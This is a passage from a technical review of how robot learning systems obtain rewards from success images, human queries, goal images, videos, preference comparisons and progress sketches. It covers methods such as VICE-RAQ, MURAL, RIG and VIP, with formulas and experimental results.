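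Fu and colleagues tested VICE only in simulation. The baseline was a classifier trained once, with failures from a random policy. They also trained policies on the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. For the "every step" version, the table shows the final distance to the goal, averaged over five runs; lower is better.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
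|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged "ant" to a spot 3 m away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder with an arm, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant barely got closer to its goal. VICE did better on all three tasks and outperformed the true signal on two. The true signal is always correct but sparse, whereas the learned f rises gradually towards the goal and so works as a dense reward. On the pushing task, VICE performed about as well as a hand-written reward that combined the distance from arm to cylinder with the distance from cylinder to goal.

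These results took more samples than a laboratory could practically collect on a physical arm. VICE used an on-policy algorithm, and the pushing policy trained for 1,000 rounds with batches of 10,000 samples. At the pace of the real mug experiment, those ten million steps would take about 100 days nonstop. The laboratory would also have to supply the 10,000 examples of success, each paired with an action, and a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't include an action.

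### Asking about the highest-scoring image

Singh and colleagues (2019) took a different route to the same problem and had a person label some of the robot's images during training. They call this reinforcement learning with active queries, or RAQ. At fixed intervals, the program picks the image with the highest success probability among those collected since the last query:

k = arg maxₜ log p(y = 1 | sₜ)

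The person answers yes or no, the image joins the training set with that label, and the classifier trains a little more.

Research on active learning, where a program chooses which data a person should label, more often recommends the image the classifier is least certain about. Suppose three images score 0.02, 0.5 and 0.97. The usual rule picks the one at 0.5, because its label should improve the classifier's overall accuracy the most. But overall accuracy matters little here, because the policy is trained to reach high-scoring images and errors do harm mainly there. If the image at 0.97 is a failure, labeling it corrects a false positive that the policy would soon have been trained to reach. If it is a success, the classifier gains a positive example, which is rare early in training. The image at 0.5 is most likely another failure. Singh and colleagues report that the uncertainty rule worked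 less well in practice, but they give no figures for the comparison.

RAQ needs few labels from people, but its classifier learns only from the steps they label. In the experiments on the real arm, they labelled between 0.2% and 0.4% of the steps.

### VICE-RAQ on the mug task

The final method, VICE-RAQ, combines the two and adapts them to a physical robot. On the mug task, it runs as follows.

A person supplies 80 images of the mug on the coaster and no images of failure. The policy and the discriminator start with random weights, so at first the gripper moves more or less at random, and the replay buffer fills with images of the mug elsewhere on the table. To train the discriminator, the program draws some of the 80 images as successes and some images from the buffer as failures. It draws from the whole buffer, including the experience of earlier policies, which makes the method off-policy.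 In theory, samples from earlier policies need reweighting, but Singh and colleagues omit this step, as previous work on similar methods had done without harm. An image that once earned an undeserved high score therefore stays among the failures for the rest of training.

The discriminator's formula contains π(a|s), so each photograph of success must be paired with an action. The program samples this action from the current policy, given the photograph. By the end of training, the policy should act as an expert would, so the sampled actions should match those an expert would have supplied.

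Soft actor-critic then trains the policy with f(s) as the reward, recomputed for each batch. Every 250 steps, or about every three and a half minutes, the program shows the person the highest-scoring image since the last query and asks whether it shows the finished task. If the person says yes, the program adds the image to the 80 photographs. Otherwise nothing changes, because the buffer already contains that image as a failure.

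So in VICE-RAQ, unlike in RAQ, only the person's yes answers help train the classifier. The policy's own experience corrects false positives, and the person adds new examples of success. The 25 queries in the mug task can add at most 25 images to the original 80. But those images show the mug after the robot has pushed it, with the gripper wherever the policy leaves it, and may provide the variety that the prepared photographs lack.

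The last ingredient, mixup, addresses a habit of neural networks. They often switch abruptly from near 0 to near 1 at some boundary between failures and successes, and a reward of that shape is hardly better than a sparse one. Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of two images and their labels:

s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

If λ is 0.7, a photograph of success blended with an image of failure gets the label 0.7. The program draws a new λ for each blend, and the discriminator learns to change its output gradually between the two kinds of image. In simulation, mixup helped a great deal with opening a door and picking up a ball but made pushing a mug slightly worse.

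### Three tasks on a real arm

Singh and colleagues trained a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints, to push the mug, drape a cloth over a box and insert a book into a shelf. The policy again received only camera images, and each task came with 80 photographs of successful outcomes. The table gives the success rates over ten trials. Only two of the methods use queries.

| Task | Practice | Queries | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE (off-policy) | Classifier trained once |
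|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 steps (about 90 minutes) | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 25,000 steps (about 4 hours) | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Insert a book into a shelf | 19,000 steps (about 3 hours) | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The clearest result is in the last column, where the classifier trained once failed in all 30 trials and VICE-RAQ succeeded in all 30. Smaller differences are less certain. The gap between VICE-RAQ and RAQ on the mug could be partly luck, because ten successes in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 69 to 100%, and six in ten give about 26 to 88%.

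Ten trials also measure only how reliable a trained policy is, not how often training produces a good one, and the simulated experiments suggest that this varies a lot. In simulation, Singh and colleagues ran each method five times per task, with images of 48 by 48 pixels and only ten success examples. Some runs of RAQ and of VICE learned to open a cabinet door and others failed, while VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% in all five. VICE without queries learned to push the simulated mug in every run, yet it scored 0% on the real one. The robot results cannot show whether this was due to a difference between the two settings or to one unlucky training run. Singh and colleagues released the code for the simulated experiments, so other researchers can at least repeat those.

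Despite these doubts, the experiments showed that a robot arm could learn from camera images in a few hours without a reward formula, a sensor on the object or a demonstration. VICE-RAQ only needs someone who can recognise when the task is done, while HIL-SERL needs someone who can do the task by remote control to provide demonstrations and corrections.

### What a set of pictures can express

The bookshelf had several empty slots, and a book in any of them counted as a success. The photographs showed books placed in different slots, and the arm started each episode in a different position. The trained policy usually chose the slot nearest the arm's starting position. If the reward had instead been similarity to one goal image, the arm would have had to aim for the same slot every time. A classifier trained on varied examples can learn what they have in common, in this case that the book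 is in one of the free slots.

The cloth task shows what pictures add to a reward based on the robot's own position. Singh and colleagues counted a drape as successful only if the cloth lay without crumpling or wrinkles. As the first section noted, the policy rewarded for gripper position may have failed because its reward ignored the cloth or because it had no camera. The table partly separates these explanations, because the policy trained against a fixed classifier had the same camera as the others and still failed in all ten trials. A camera was therefore not enough, and success also required a reward that stayed accurate as the policy changed.

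Photographs leave some things open, however. In Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, the point takes the form of Bayes' rule. Write p_U(s) for how often the person who supplied the examples visits state s. The probability that s counts as success is then

p(e = 1 | s) = p_U(s | e = 1) · p_U(e = 1) / p_U(s)

The photographs show which states occur among the successes, p_U(s | e = 1), but not how often the person visited each state overall, p_U(s). Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of someone who tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly handles the shelves near the floor. Eye-level placements are common among the examples and rare in the robot's experience, so the algorithm treats them as better, although they may be much harder for the robot and no more useful to the person. Any method that learns from success examples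 has to assume something about p_U(s). Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier methods, including VICE, implicitly assumed that the person visits each state as often as the robot does.

### When successes count as failures

VICE labels everything the policy produces as a failure. Nearly all of these labels are correct at the start of training, but the share of wrong labels grows as the policy improves. Once the arm puts the mug on the coaster, the buffer contains images of success labeled 0. Even an image that a person has just confirmed as a success stays in the buffer as a failure.

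In principle, a classifier can still reward success more than failure despite this. Suppose half of the images in the buffer show the mug on the coaster, and the program draws equally from the photographs and the buffer. An ideal classifier that could not distinguish the photographs from the robot's own successes would score each success at 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, and each failure at 0. Even if the whole buffer consisted of successes, their score would fall only to 0.5.

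A real network can reduce its training loss further by finding some other difference between the two sources, such as the lighting in the 80 photographs or the position of the gripper. Its scores for the robot's successes then fall towards its scores for failures, so the policy gains less and less reward from completing the task. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe this effect in adversarial imitation, a close relative of VICE that compares the policy's episodes with whole demonstrations. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured it using a simulated agent that moved around a small grid and followed instructions such as "go to the yellow key". When they used the true reward to remove successful episodes from the examples treated as failures, the agent needed at most a tenth as much experience.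 Without any remedy, it could not solve even the easiest of four levels.

A result from a grid world is weak evidence of how large the effect is on a physical arm. Singh and colleagues' policies reached ten out of ten, so the mislabelled successes did not prevent them from learning the task in a few hours of training. The confirmed images that their queries added may have helped by making the successes in the two sets look more alike. Mixup may also have helped, because it discourages extreme scores. Both explanations are guesses, since no experiment on the arm tested them.

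Xu and Denil's remedy is to treat the policy's experience as unlabelled. Suppose a fraction η of it consists of successes. Let L(X) be the average loss from labelling the images in set X as failures. The experience is a mixture, so

L(experience) = η · L(successes) + (1 − η) · L(failures)

The program needs the last term to train the classifier, but it can't compute that term directly, because nobody has picked out the failures. It can compute the other two, if it assumes that the robot's successes look like the examples, and subtract:

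(1 − η) · L(failures) = L(experience) − η · L(examples)

The true value cannot be negative, but a large network can overfit until the estimate becomes negative, so Xu and Denil keep the estimate from falling much below zero. In their tests, which included two image-based manipulation tasks, this correction outperformed a strong version of adversarial imitation by a large margin.

Someone still has to choose η, and the right value changes as the policy improves. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same correction to a fixed dataset and sets η to 0.5 throughout. Żołna and colleagues avoid estimating η when a robot has many possible instructions. They pair a successful episode with a randomly chosen different instruction, which almost always makes it a true failure. This doesn't work for a robot with only one task, such as pushing a particular mug,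 because there is no other instruction to use.

Xu and Denil also used the unlabelled-data method against the opposite error, the false positives of a classifier trained once. They trained a second network to recognise states that resemble the labelled data, and set the reward to zero everywhere else. The policy then gets no reward for reaching states where the reward model has never been checked, even if it completes the task in a way that doesn't resemble the labelled data.

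### Learning the value directly

Eysenbach and colleagues left out the reward altogether. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains one classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the policy will succeed at some point in the future, which makes it a kind of Q-function. The success examples get the label 1. An ordinary step gets a label that depends on the classifier's own output C′ at the next step:

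y = γw / (1 + γw), where w = C′ / (1 − C′)

With γ = 0.99, a step that leads to a state with C′ = 0.4 gets a label of about 0.40, and one that leads to C′ = 0.01 gets about 0.01. High values spread backwards from the success examples through the states that precede them, much as rewards spread through an ordinary critic. VICE would label both steps 0, treating even a state on the way to success as a failure.

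Eysenbach and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. It learned to pick an object from a bin and to hammer a nail, while VICE and the other baselines made no progress on either. The comparison did not include VICE-RAQ, so no person answered queries. On those seven tasks, though, the policy received object positions instead of images. From images, it learned to clear an object off a table and to reach for objects, including objects of sizes that the examples didn't show. No method they tried learned the harder tasks from images.

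Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, worked on a different weakness, which is that a well-trained classifier can be too confident. If it scores every state short of the goal at practically zero, the policy again has nothing to follow. To score a state s, their method asks how well a classifier could fit each possible label. It trains one classifier with s added to the data as a success and another with s added as a failure. If p₁ is the probability that the first gives to success at s, and p₀ the probability that the second gives to failure, the reward is

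r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

In a region that the robot has visited often without success, the first classifier struggles to fit its added label, so the reward is low. In a region that it has never visited, both labels fit easily and the reward is near 0.5. The policy therefore has a reason to explore. Li and colleagues prove that if every state is learned separately, the reward is exactly

r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

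where G counts how often s appears among the success examples and N how often the policy has visited it. An unvisited state scores 1/2, and a state with eight visits and no success example scores 1/10. A network also generalises between similar states, so unvisited states near the examples score higher than unvisited states far away.

Training two classifiers for every state would take far too long. Li and colleagues' method, MURAL, instead prepares one network in advance so that a single training step approximates each classifier. In simulation, MURAL outperformed VICE on two mazes, three arm tasks, a walking ant and a multi-fingered hand, though none of these tasks used a camera. In one test, the policy trained with VICE got stuck at a spot that was close to the goal in a straight line but cut off from it, while the policy trained with MURAL went around.

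MURAL still treats the policy's own states as failures. By the formula, a state that appears as often among the robot's visits as among the success examples gets a reward of 1/2, no more than a state the robot has never seen. The method fixes the lack of guidance early in training, but it still labels successes as failures.

### What came after

The physical systems described in the previous section did not use this approach. HIL-SERL trains its classifier before practice begins, as in the naive method, and relies on the operator to supply examples of failure. Demonstrations and corrections also keep the policy close to sensible behaviour, so it presumably produces fewer images unlike those in the classifier's training data. HIL-SERL requires more human effort than VICE-RAQ, but its reward does not keep changing during training, and it has handled much more precise tasks. Large pretrained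 models that score video could remove the need to photograph each task, although policies can exploit those models too.

The methods in this section that score single images work only when success is visible in the image. Żołna and colleagues, for example, used the instruction "pick up a box in front of you". Once the agent holds the box, the final image doesn't show where the box was when the instruction was given, so they had to give their discriminator a memory and train it on the whole episode.

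## What else can a reward be learned from?

Robots have learned from rewards based on a single goal image, demonstrations, videos of people, or people's judgements of recorded attempts. Some have practised without a task. These sources differ in how much work they require from a person and in what that person can express. A goal image takes seconds to make but shows only how the scene should look at the end. Comparisons between attempts can also convey how the robot should move, but a person has to make hundreds of them.

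### Distance to a goal image

Singh and colleagues gave their classifier 80 photographs for each task. With only one photograph, the simplest reward is minus the pixel-by-pixel difference between the camera image and the goal image. Suppose the robot must push a puck that covers 50 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 image. When the puck is away from its goal, about 100 pixels differ, 50 where the puck is and 50 where it should be. This count is the same whether the puck is 5 or 50 centimetres away, so the reward gives no guidance until the puck overlaps its target. If the arm covers 1,000 pixels, up to 2,000 more differ when the arm is in the wrong place. The robot then gains far more reward by matching the arm's pose in the goal image than by moving the puck.

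*Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (Sermanet, Xu and Levine, 2016) adds that a goal image doesn't indicate which of its features matter. A reward based on such an image may depend more on the shadow across a door than on whether the door is open.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, compress the images before comparing them. An encoder network e turns each image s into a short list of numbers z, called its latent code, and a decoder network rebuilds the image from the code. Together they form a variational autoencoder, whose training minimises

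reconstruction error + β · KL( q(z|s) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term makes the code keep what the decoder needs to redraw the scene, such as the position of the puck. In the second, KL is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it pushes the codes towards a standard bell curve. The weight β balances the two terms. The reward for being in state s when the goal image is g is then

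r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

The bell curve also lets the robot set its own goals. Any code drawn from it should correspond to a plausible scene, so the robot can draw one at random and try to reach that scene. In this method, called RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), the arm first moves at random to collect images for the autoencoder. The policy then practises on imagined goals, and a person provides a real goal image only after training. RIG also uses hindsight relabelling, taking half of the replacement goals from later in the same episode and drawing the other half from the bell curve. The latent distance gives a reward for any pair of codes, so nobody has to write the program that checks which goal a state satisfies.

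A Sawyer arm learned to reach positions shown in goal images after 10,000 samples, or about an hour of practice. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000. Over 15 test episodes, the puck ended up 4.5 centimetres from its goal on average, compared with 14.9 centimetres for a policy that used hindsight relabelling and pixel differences. An error of 4.5 centimetres would still not meet the three-centimetre threshold that Singh and colleagues used for their simulated mug.

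RIG can waste practice on impossible goals. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that drawing goals from the bell curve assumes that the robot can reach every state in its data at any time. If the robot has practised with both a red puck and a blue one, some of its goals will show a red puck when only the blue one is present, and the robot cannot reach those goals by pushing. The paper instead chooses goals that fit the current scene. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) argues that this only partly solves the problem, because the model still has no explicit knowledge of physics. It proposes an autoencoder with physical knowledge built in.

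### Distance measured in time

A plug held just outside its socket looks much like an inserted plug, though inserting it may take many more steps. If distance to the goal is based on appearance, the robot will seem almost finished. Distance can instead be defined as the time needed to finish the task.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, learn such a distance from videos of people. Imagine a reward of −1 at every step until the goal and 0 once there. The value of an image is then minus the discounted number of steps remaining. Written as a distance d, which is zero at the goal, it satisfies

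d(o) = 1 + γd(o′)

where o′ is the image after o. With γ = 0.98, an image 10 steps from the goal has a distance of about 9, and an image 100 steps away has a distance of about 43. The method, VIP, trains a network φ so that ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ serves as this distance. It takes clips from Ego4D, a large collection of videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, and treats the last frame of each clip as the goal. One part of the training objective pulls the first and last frames together, and the other enforces the relation above between neighbouring frames.

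Learning a value function normally requires a record of actions, which videos of people lack. Ma and colleagues rewrite the problem in a mathematically equivalent form (its dual) that does not include actions. They assume that each action has a predictable result.

The robot's reward at each step is the reduction in distance, d(o) − d(o′). Ma and colleagues note that this equals a plain distance reward plus a potential-based shaping term. VIP's network computes the potential directly from the image, so no separate program has to find the object first.

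Ma and colleagues tested the reward on a physical Franka arm with about 20 demonstrations per task. The policy learned offline by copying the demonstrated actions, with each action weighted by exp(τR), where R is VIP's reward and τ is a constant. An action with τR = 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with τR = 0. The table gives success rates over ten trials. R3M is an earlier image representation trained on the same collection of videos.

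| Task | Plain copying, VIP features | Weighted by VIP reward | Weighted by R3M reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Place a toy melon | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

The first two columns use the same image features, so the gap between them comes from the reward. When Ma and colleagues trained the VIP network on only the 20 or so robot demonstrations, every policy failed completely, so the human videos were essential. However, the arm never practised using the reward, so the policy had little chance to exploit it.

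A simulated kitchen was a harder test because a planner searched directly for movements with a high reward. As the planner considered more candidates, its success rate with VIP rose from about 30% to 44%. With other image representations it often fell, which suggests that the planner was finding high rewards unrelated to progress. VIP's reward closely tracked a hand-written one from at least one camera angle on only eight of the 12 kitchen tasks.

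*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) learns a related quantity from a robot's own episodes, including its actions. A classifier receives a state, an action and a possible goal, and learns to tell whether the goal is a state from later in that episode or a random one from elsewhere. Suppose a scene follows an action 2% of the time but makes up only 0.1% of the data. An ideal classifier can recover the ratio of these two frequencies, which is 20, and the policy can choose the action with the highest ratio for its goal. The classifier acts as a value function, so nobody has to define a reward. The method achieved higher success rates than earlier methods on a range of tasks, including some with image inputs.

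More recent robots also measure progress by time. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) lists π*₀.₆ among the systems that train a distance-to-goal value function. The next section discusses π*₀.₆ and other large pretrained policies.

### Working backwards from demonstrations

A goal image leaves out everything that happens before the end, whereas a demonstration shows the whole task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. Many functions would. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every behaviour equally good, including the demonstrated one. The maximum-entropy version narrows the choice by assuming that people produce an episode τ with probability

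p(τ) = exp( R(s₁) + … + R(s_T) ) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible episode. Suppose only two episodes are possible. If the demonstrated one has a total reward of 2 and the other has 0, the demonstration has a probability of 0.88. If both have a total reward of 2, its probability is only 0.5. Training adjusts the reward function to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, so the function must give them more reward than the alternatives.

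Nobody can list all the alternatives on a physical robot. The program can estimate Z by running many trials with the current policy, but Sermanet and colleagues note that this is a form of adversarial training, as with the discriminator in the previous section, and has the same instability. They also warn that a complex reward model would overfit a handful of demonstrations.

They make a drastic simplification. A network already trained to classify photographs turns each video frame into a set of features, and their model treats each feature as independent of the others and of time. In the simplest case, the reward for feature x is, up to a constant,

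R(x) = −(x − μ)² / 2σ²

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the demonstrations. A value 3 away from the mean costs 4.5 if σ is 1 but only 0.045 if σ is 10. Features that vary widely between demonstrations, perhaps because of the lighting, therefore have little effect. A single goal image can't supply this information because it shows no variation.

For tasks with several steps, a program splits each video into segments so that the frames within each segment are as similar as possible. Every segment after the first gets its own reward, with twice the range of the previous one, so the robot earns some reward for partial progress and the most for finishing. A linear classifier for each step identified the steps slightly more accurately than a method based on 32 selected features.

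Sermanet and colleagues tested these rewards on a real door, with 11 videos as examples. The arm started with a hand-guided motion that opened the door about 10% of the time. In each of 11 rounds, it tried ten variations and shifted towards those with higher rewards. It reached 100% success about as quickly as an arm rewarded through a sensor on the door handle, even when the videos showed only human hands. This was a modest test of the reward, though, because the starting motion already succeeded sometimes and the reward only had to pick out its better variations.

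The same method had trouble with pouring, which Sermanet and colleagues tested on videos but not on a robot. In one video, the reward stayed flat while liquid filled the glass, probably because the transparent liquid looked too much like the glass. Even if a demonstration shows every step of a task, the reward captures only the steps that change the image features.

### One video of a person as the instruction

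Eleven videos of one door teach a reward for opening doors and nothing else. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, instead train a network to judge whether two videos show the same task. Most of the training videos come from Something-Something-V2, a collection of about 220,000 clips of people performing 174 kinds of action with everyday objects. The rest show a robot. The network R receives three clips at a time, of which d and d′ show the same task and d″ shows another, and learns to maximise

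log R(d, d′) + log(1 − R(d, d″))

The network learns, for example, to score a hand closing a cupboard as similar to a gripper closing a drawer. A person sets a new task by filming it once, and the reward is the network's score for how similar the robot's behaviour is to that film.

Because the network scores clips instead of single images, the reward can also depend on how the scene looked at the start. Chen and colleagues give the example of moving two objects apart, where success depends on how close together they were to begin with.

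They tested the reward on a WidowX200, a small robot arm, after training the network on 80 robot demonstrations of each of two tasks. A second network predicted video of what would happen after many possible action sequences, and the arm carried out the sequence with the highest score instead of learning a policy. The test scene was new, with a toy kitchen in place of a file cabinet, and so was one of the two test tasks.

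| Training videos | Close a door (familiar task) | Move a box left (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Robot only | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Robot and 2 human tasks | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The arm succeeded in 27 of 40 trials with added human videos of six tasks, compared with 11 of 40 with robot videos alone, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. But this was the best of four settings, and the others gave 14 to 20 successes. The experiment therefore supports adding varied human video but gives little evidence about how much to add.

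The network recognises the kind of action better than its details. In simulation, a version trained without human videos closed a drawer in 67% of trials but turned a tap to the right in only 1%, apparently because it favoured the same part of the scene whatever the instruction video showed. Chen and colleagues tested only coarse tasks and say that precise ones remain an open problem. Their method also needs task labels for all its videos. According to Liang and colleagues, most inverse reinforcement learning requires new demonstrations whenever the task changes. This is one motivation for the general video reward models covered in a later section.

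### Comparing two attempts

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, particularly on a robot whose body is unlike a person's, but easy to recognise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, show a person two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and ask which is better. A network learns a reward that predicts the answers. If R₁ and R₂ are its total rewards for the two clips, then the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

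P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The training loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. If the rewards in the first clip total 2 and those in the second total 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person does. If the person picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the rewards in the second clip and lowers those in the first.

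People sometimes press the wrong button even when one option is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. A mistaken answer can then add at most about 3 to the loss, so the network doesn't have to distort its rewards to explain it. This corrects for random mistakes but not consistent bias. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, warns that a learned reward may be poor if it ignores the ways raters are irrational.

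While the policy trains on the current reward, the program selects pairs of clips from the policy's latest behaviour, and the reward network learns from the answers. Three networks make separate predictions, and the program asks about the pairs on which they disagree most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human answers did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Contractors answered most of the questions, at three to five seconds each. On seven Atari games, 5,500 answers gave more mixed results. Christiano and colleagues also trained a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips in under an hour, with 900 answers of their own. It would be hard to write a reward for a backflip or to demonstrate one on such a robot.

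When raters gave all their answers at the start of training, the learned reward covered only part of the task. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The remedy, as with a classifier trained once, is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. More labels do not correct errors that the raters cannot see. A later section describes a simulated hand whose position in front of the camera misled its raters.

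These experiments ran entirely in simulation. Liang and colleagues have since trained a reward model for physical robots on comparisons generated by a program, without asking people. The program pairs a successful episode with a failed one, or a video with a partly reversed copy, so the better of the two is known in advance. They report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternatives across several uses of the model.

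### Drawing a curve of progress

A comparison provides a single preference for a few seconds of work. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) get much more information from each episode in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. A person moves through a video of the robot and draws a curve from 0 to 1 that shows how far the task has progressed, and can label hundreds of frames a minute.

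Cabi and colleagues found that people largely agreed on which frames in an episode were better but used the scale differently. They therefore train the reward network r mainly on the order of the frames. If the sketch places frame b more than 0.2 above frame a, the loss is

max( 0, r(a) − r(b) + 0.1 )

With r(a) = 0.40 and r(b) = 0.45, the loss is 0.05, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1. A second term separates finished from unfinished frames by pushing frames sketched above 0.85 to score at least 0.9 and all others to score at most 0.7.

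The network can then score every episode the laboratory has stored, whatever task the robot was doing. Cabi and colleagues had recorded over 400 hours of video from a Sawyer arm. To teach it to lift a green object, they sketched rewards for 894 episodes, about 2% of the relevant dataset, and trained a policy entirely from stored data. In ten trials with ordinary blocks, the arm lifted the green block eight times, and a similar policy stacked it on a red one six times. Another policy lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 trials. A lifting policy trained only on episodes of lifting never succeeded. Much of the benefit therefore came from applying a new reward to old experience, which any reliable reward model could make possible.

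In another experiment, the arm learned to insert a USB key while a person refined the reward. It started from 100 sketched demonstrations and passed 80% success within eight hours, while the person drew about 65 more sketches. HIL-SERL's later USB policy trained faster, but a person also corrected the robot's movements.

Early policies often behaved in undesired ways that the reward network scored highly, which Cabi and colleagues call delusions. A person then sketched rewards for some of those episodes and retrained the network, usually two or three times per task. Policies trained from stored data can therefore also exploit a learned reward, and correcting this depends on someone watching the robot and noticing the undesired behaviour.

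### Practice with no task

A robot can also practise before anyone has chosen a task. In skill discovery, the program picks a random code z at the start of each episode, and the policy receives z along with its observations. The algorithm rewards the policy for making different codes lead to different behaviour. In one such method, DADS (dynamics-aware discovery of skills), a network q learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state and the code. The reward is

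r = log[ q(s′ | s, z) / q̄(s′ | s) ]

where q̄ is the average prediction over all codes. Suppose code 3 makes the robot step forward with a probability of 0.8, while the average over ten codes is 0.1. A forward step under code 3 then earns log 8, or about 2.1. If every code led to the same movement, the ratio would be 1 and the reward 0. Maximising this reward increases the mutual information between code and outcome, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other.

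*Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts DADS to reuse stored experience and to gather data from several robots at once. It trains D'Kitty, an inexpensive four-legged robot, without a task reward, and concludes that learning skills this way is feasible on physical robots.

The weakness of the formula is that it doesn't measure usefulness. Ten ways of waving a leg can earn as much reward as ten directions of walking, provided the network can predict them and tell them apart. A designer can reward only travel by computing the reward from the robot's position on the floor alone, but that choice already expresses a preference for walking. Someone still has to specify what the robot should use its skills for once it has learned them.

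### Why walking robots keep their formulas

Someone who simply wants a four-legged robot to walk can write down a reward such as

r = v − aθ² − b‖u‖²

where v is the forward speed, θ the tilt of the body, u the motor torques, and a and b the weights of the penalties. An inertial sensor inside the robot measures the tilt, and the motors report their own effort. Speed is slightly harder. Haarnoja and colleagues measured it with an external motion-capture system, although a program can also estimate it from the inertial sensor and the movement of the legs. No part of this requires a camera to find an object, so the main argument against hand-written rewards in the first section hardly applies. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, observe that recent reinforcement learning on physical robots, for walking as well as manipulation, still relies on human labels or hand-written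 rewards.

Learned reward models also handle some aspects of walking poorly. Cabi and colleagues say that sketching works badly when speed matters or when a movement repeats. In a steady walk, for example, no frame is further along than another. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their simulated tasks because people cannot see torque in a video. A walking robot that wastes energy or strains its motors may look the same as one that does not.

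The formula is not always better, however. Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged "ant" stood upright. The original reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the raters' answers were more useful for training than answers generated from that reward. Deciding how much a quantity should count is harder than measuring it, and human judgement may help with that decision even when sensors can do the measuring.

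### What each source asks of a person

The table compares the sources by the human input used in these experiments. The tasks differ so much that the figures don't show how much input each source would need for the same task.

| Source | Human input | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Goal image, RIG | One image per goal after practice | One final scene, including irrelevant details |
| Goal image, VIP | A goal image and about 20 demonstrations per task | One final scene and progress towards it |
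| A few videos, Sermanet and colleagues | 11 videos and one rough demonstration by hand | A series of visible steps |
| Varied human video, Chen and colleagues | One video per new task, after 160 robot demonstrations and many labelled clips | A kind of action, including change from the start |
| Comparisons, Christiano and colleagues | 700 to 900 answers per simulated robot task | Visible outcomes and style of movement |
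| Sketches, Cabi and colleagues | 585 to 1,201 sketched episodes per task, plus demonstrations | Visible progress towards an end |
| Skill discovery | None during practice | No particular task |

Methods that need less human input per task often rely on more work done in advance. Chen and colleagues need only one video for a new task because other people have already filmed and labelled thousands of clips. Sketches, comparisons and the yes-or-no answers in VICE-RAQ require only someone who can recognise good work, although Cabi and colleagues still recorded demonstrations.

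The physical experiments differed in how much they trained a policy against the learned reward. RIG's policy trained on its reward for thousands of steps, and the USB policy trained for hours while a person kept correcting the reward. VIP used its reward only to reweight demonstrations, Chen and colleagues used theirs to rank predicted videos, and the door-opening arm made 110 attempts, starting from a motion that already worked. Good results under such limited use do not show that a reward would remain reliable through long training, when the policy could find behaviour that the reward wrongly scores highly.

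## How do large pretrained robot policies improve from outcome labels?

A robot that already succeeds half the time can learn from success-or-failure rewards on the first day, because 100 labelled attempts give it about 50 successes to compare with 50 failures. A robot that starts with random movements may need 1,000 attempts to get its first success. Each label carries one bit of information when half the attempts succeed, but only about 0.01 bits on average when one in 1,000 does.

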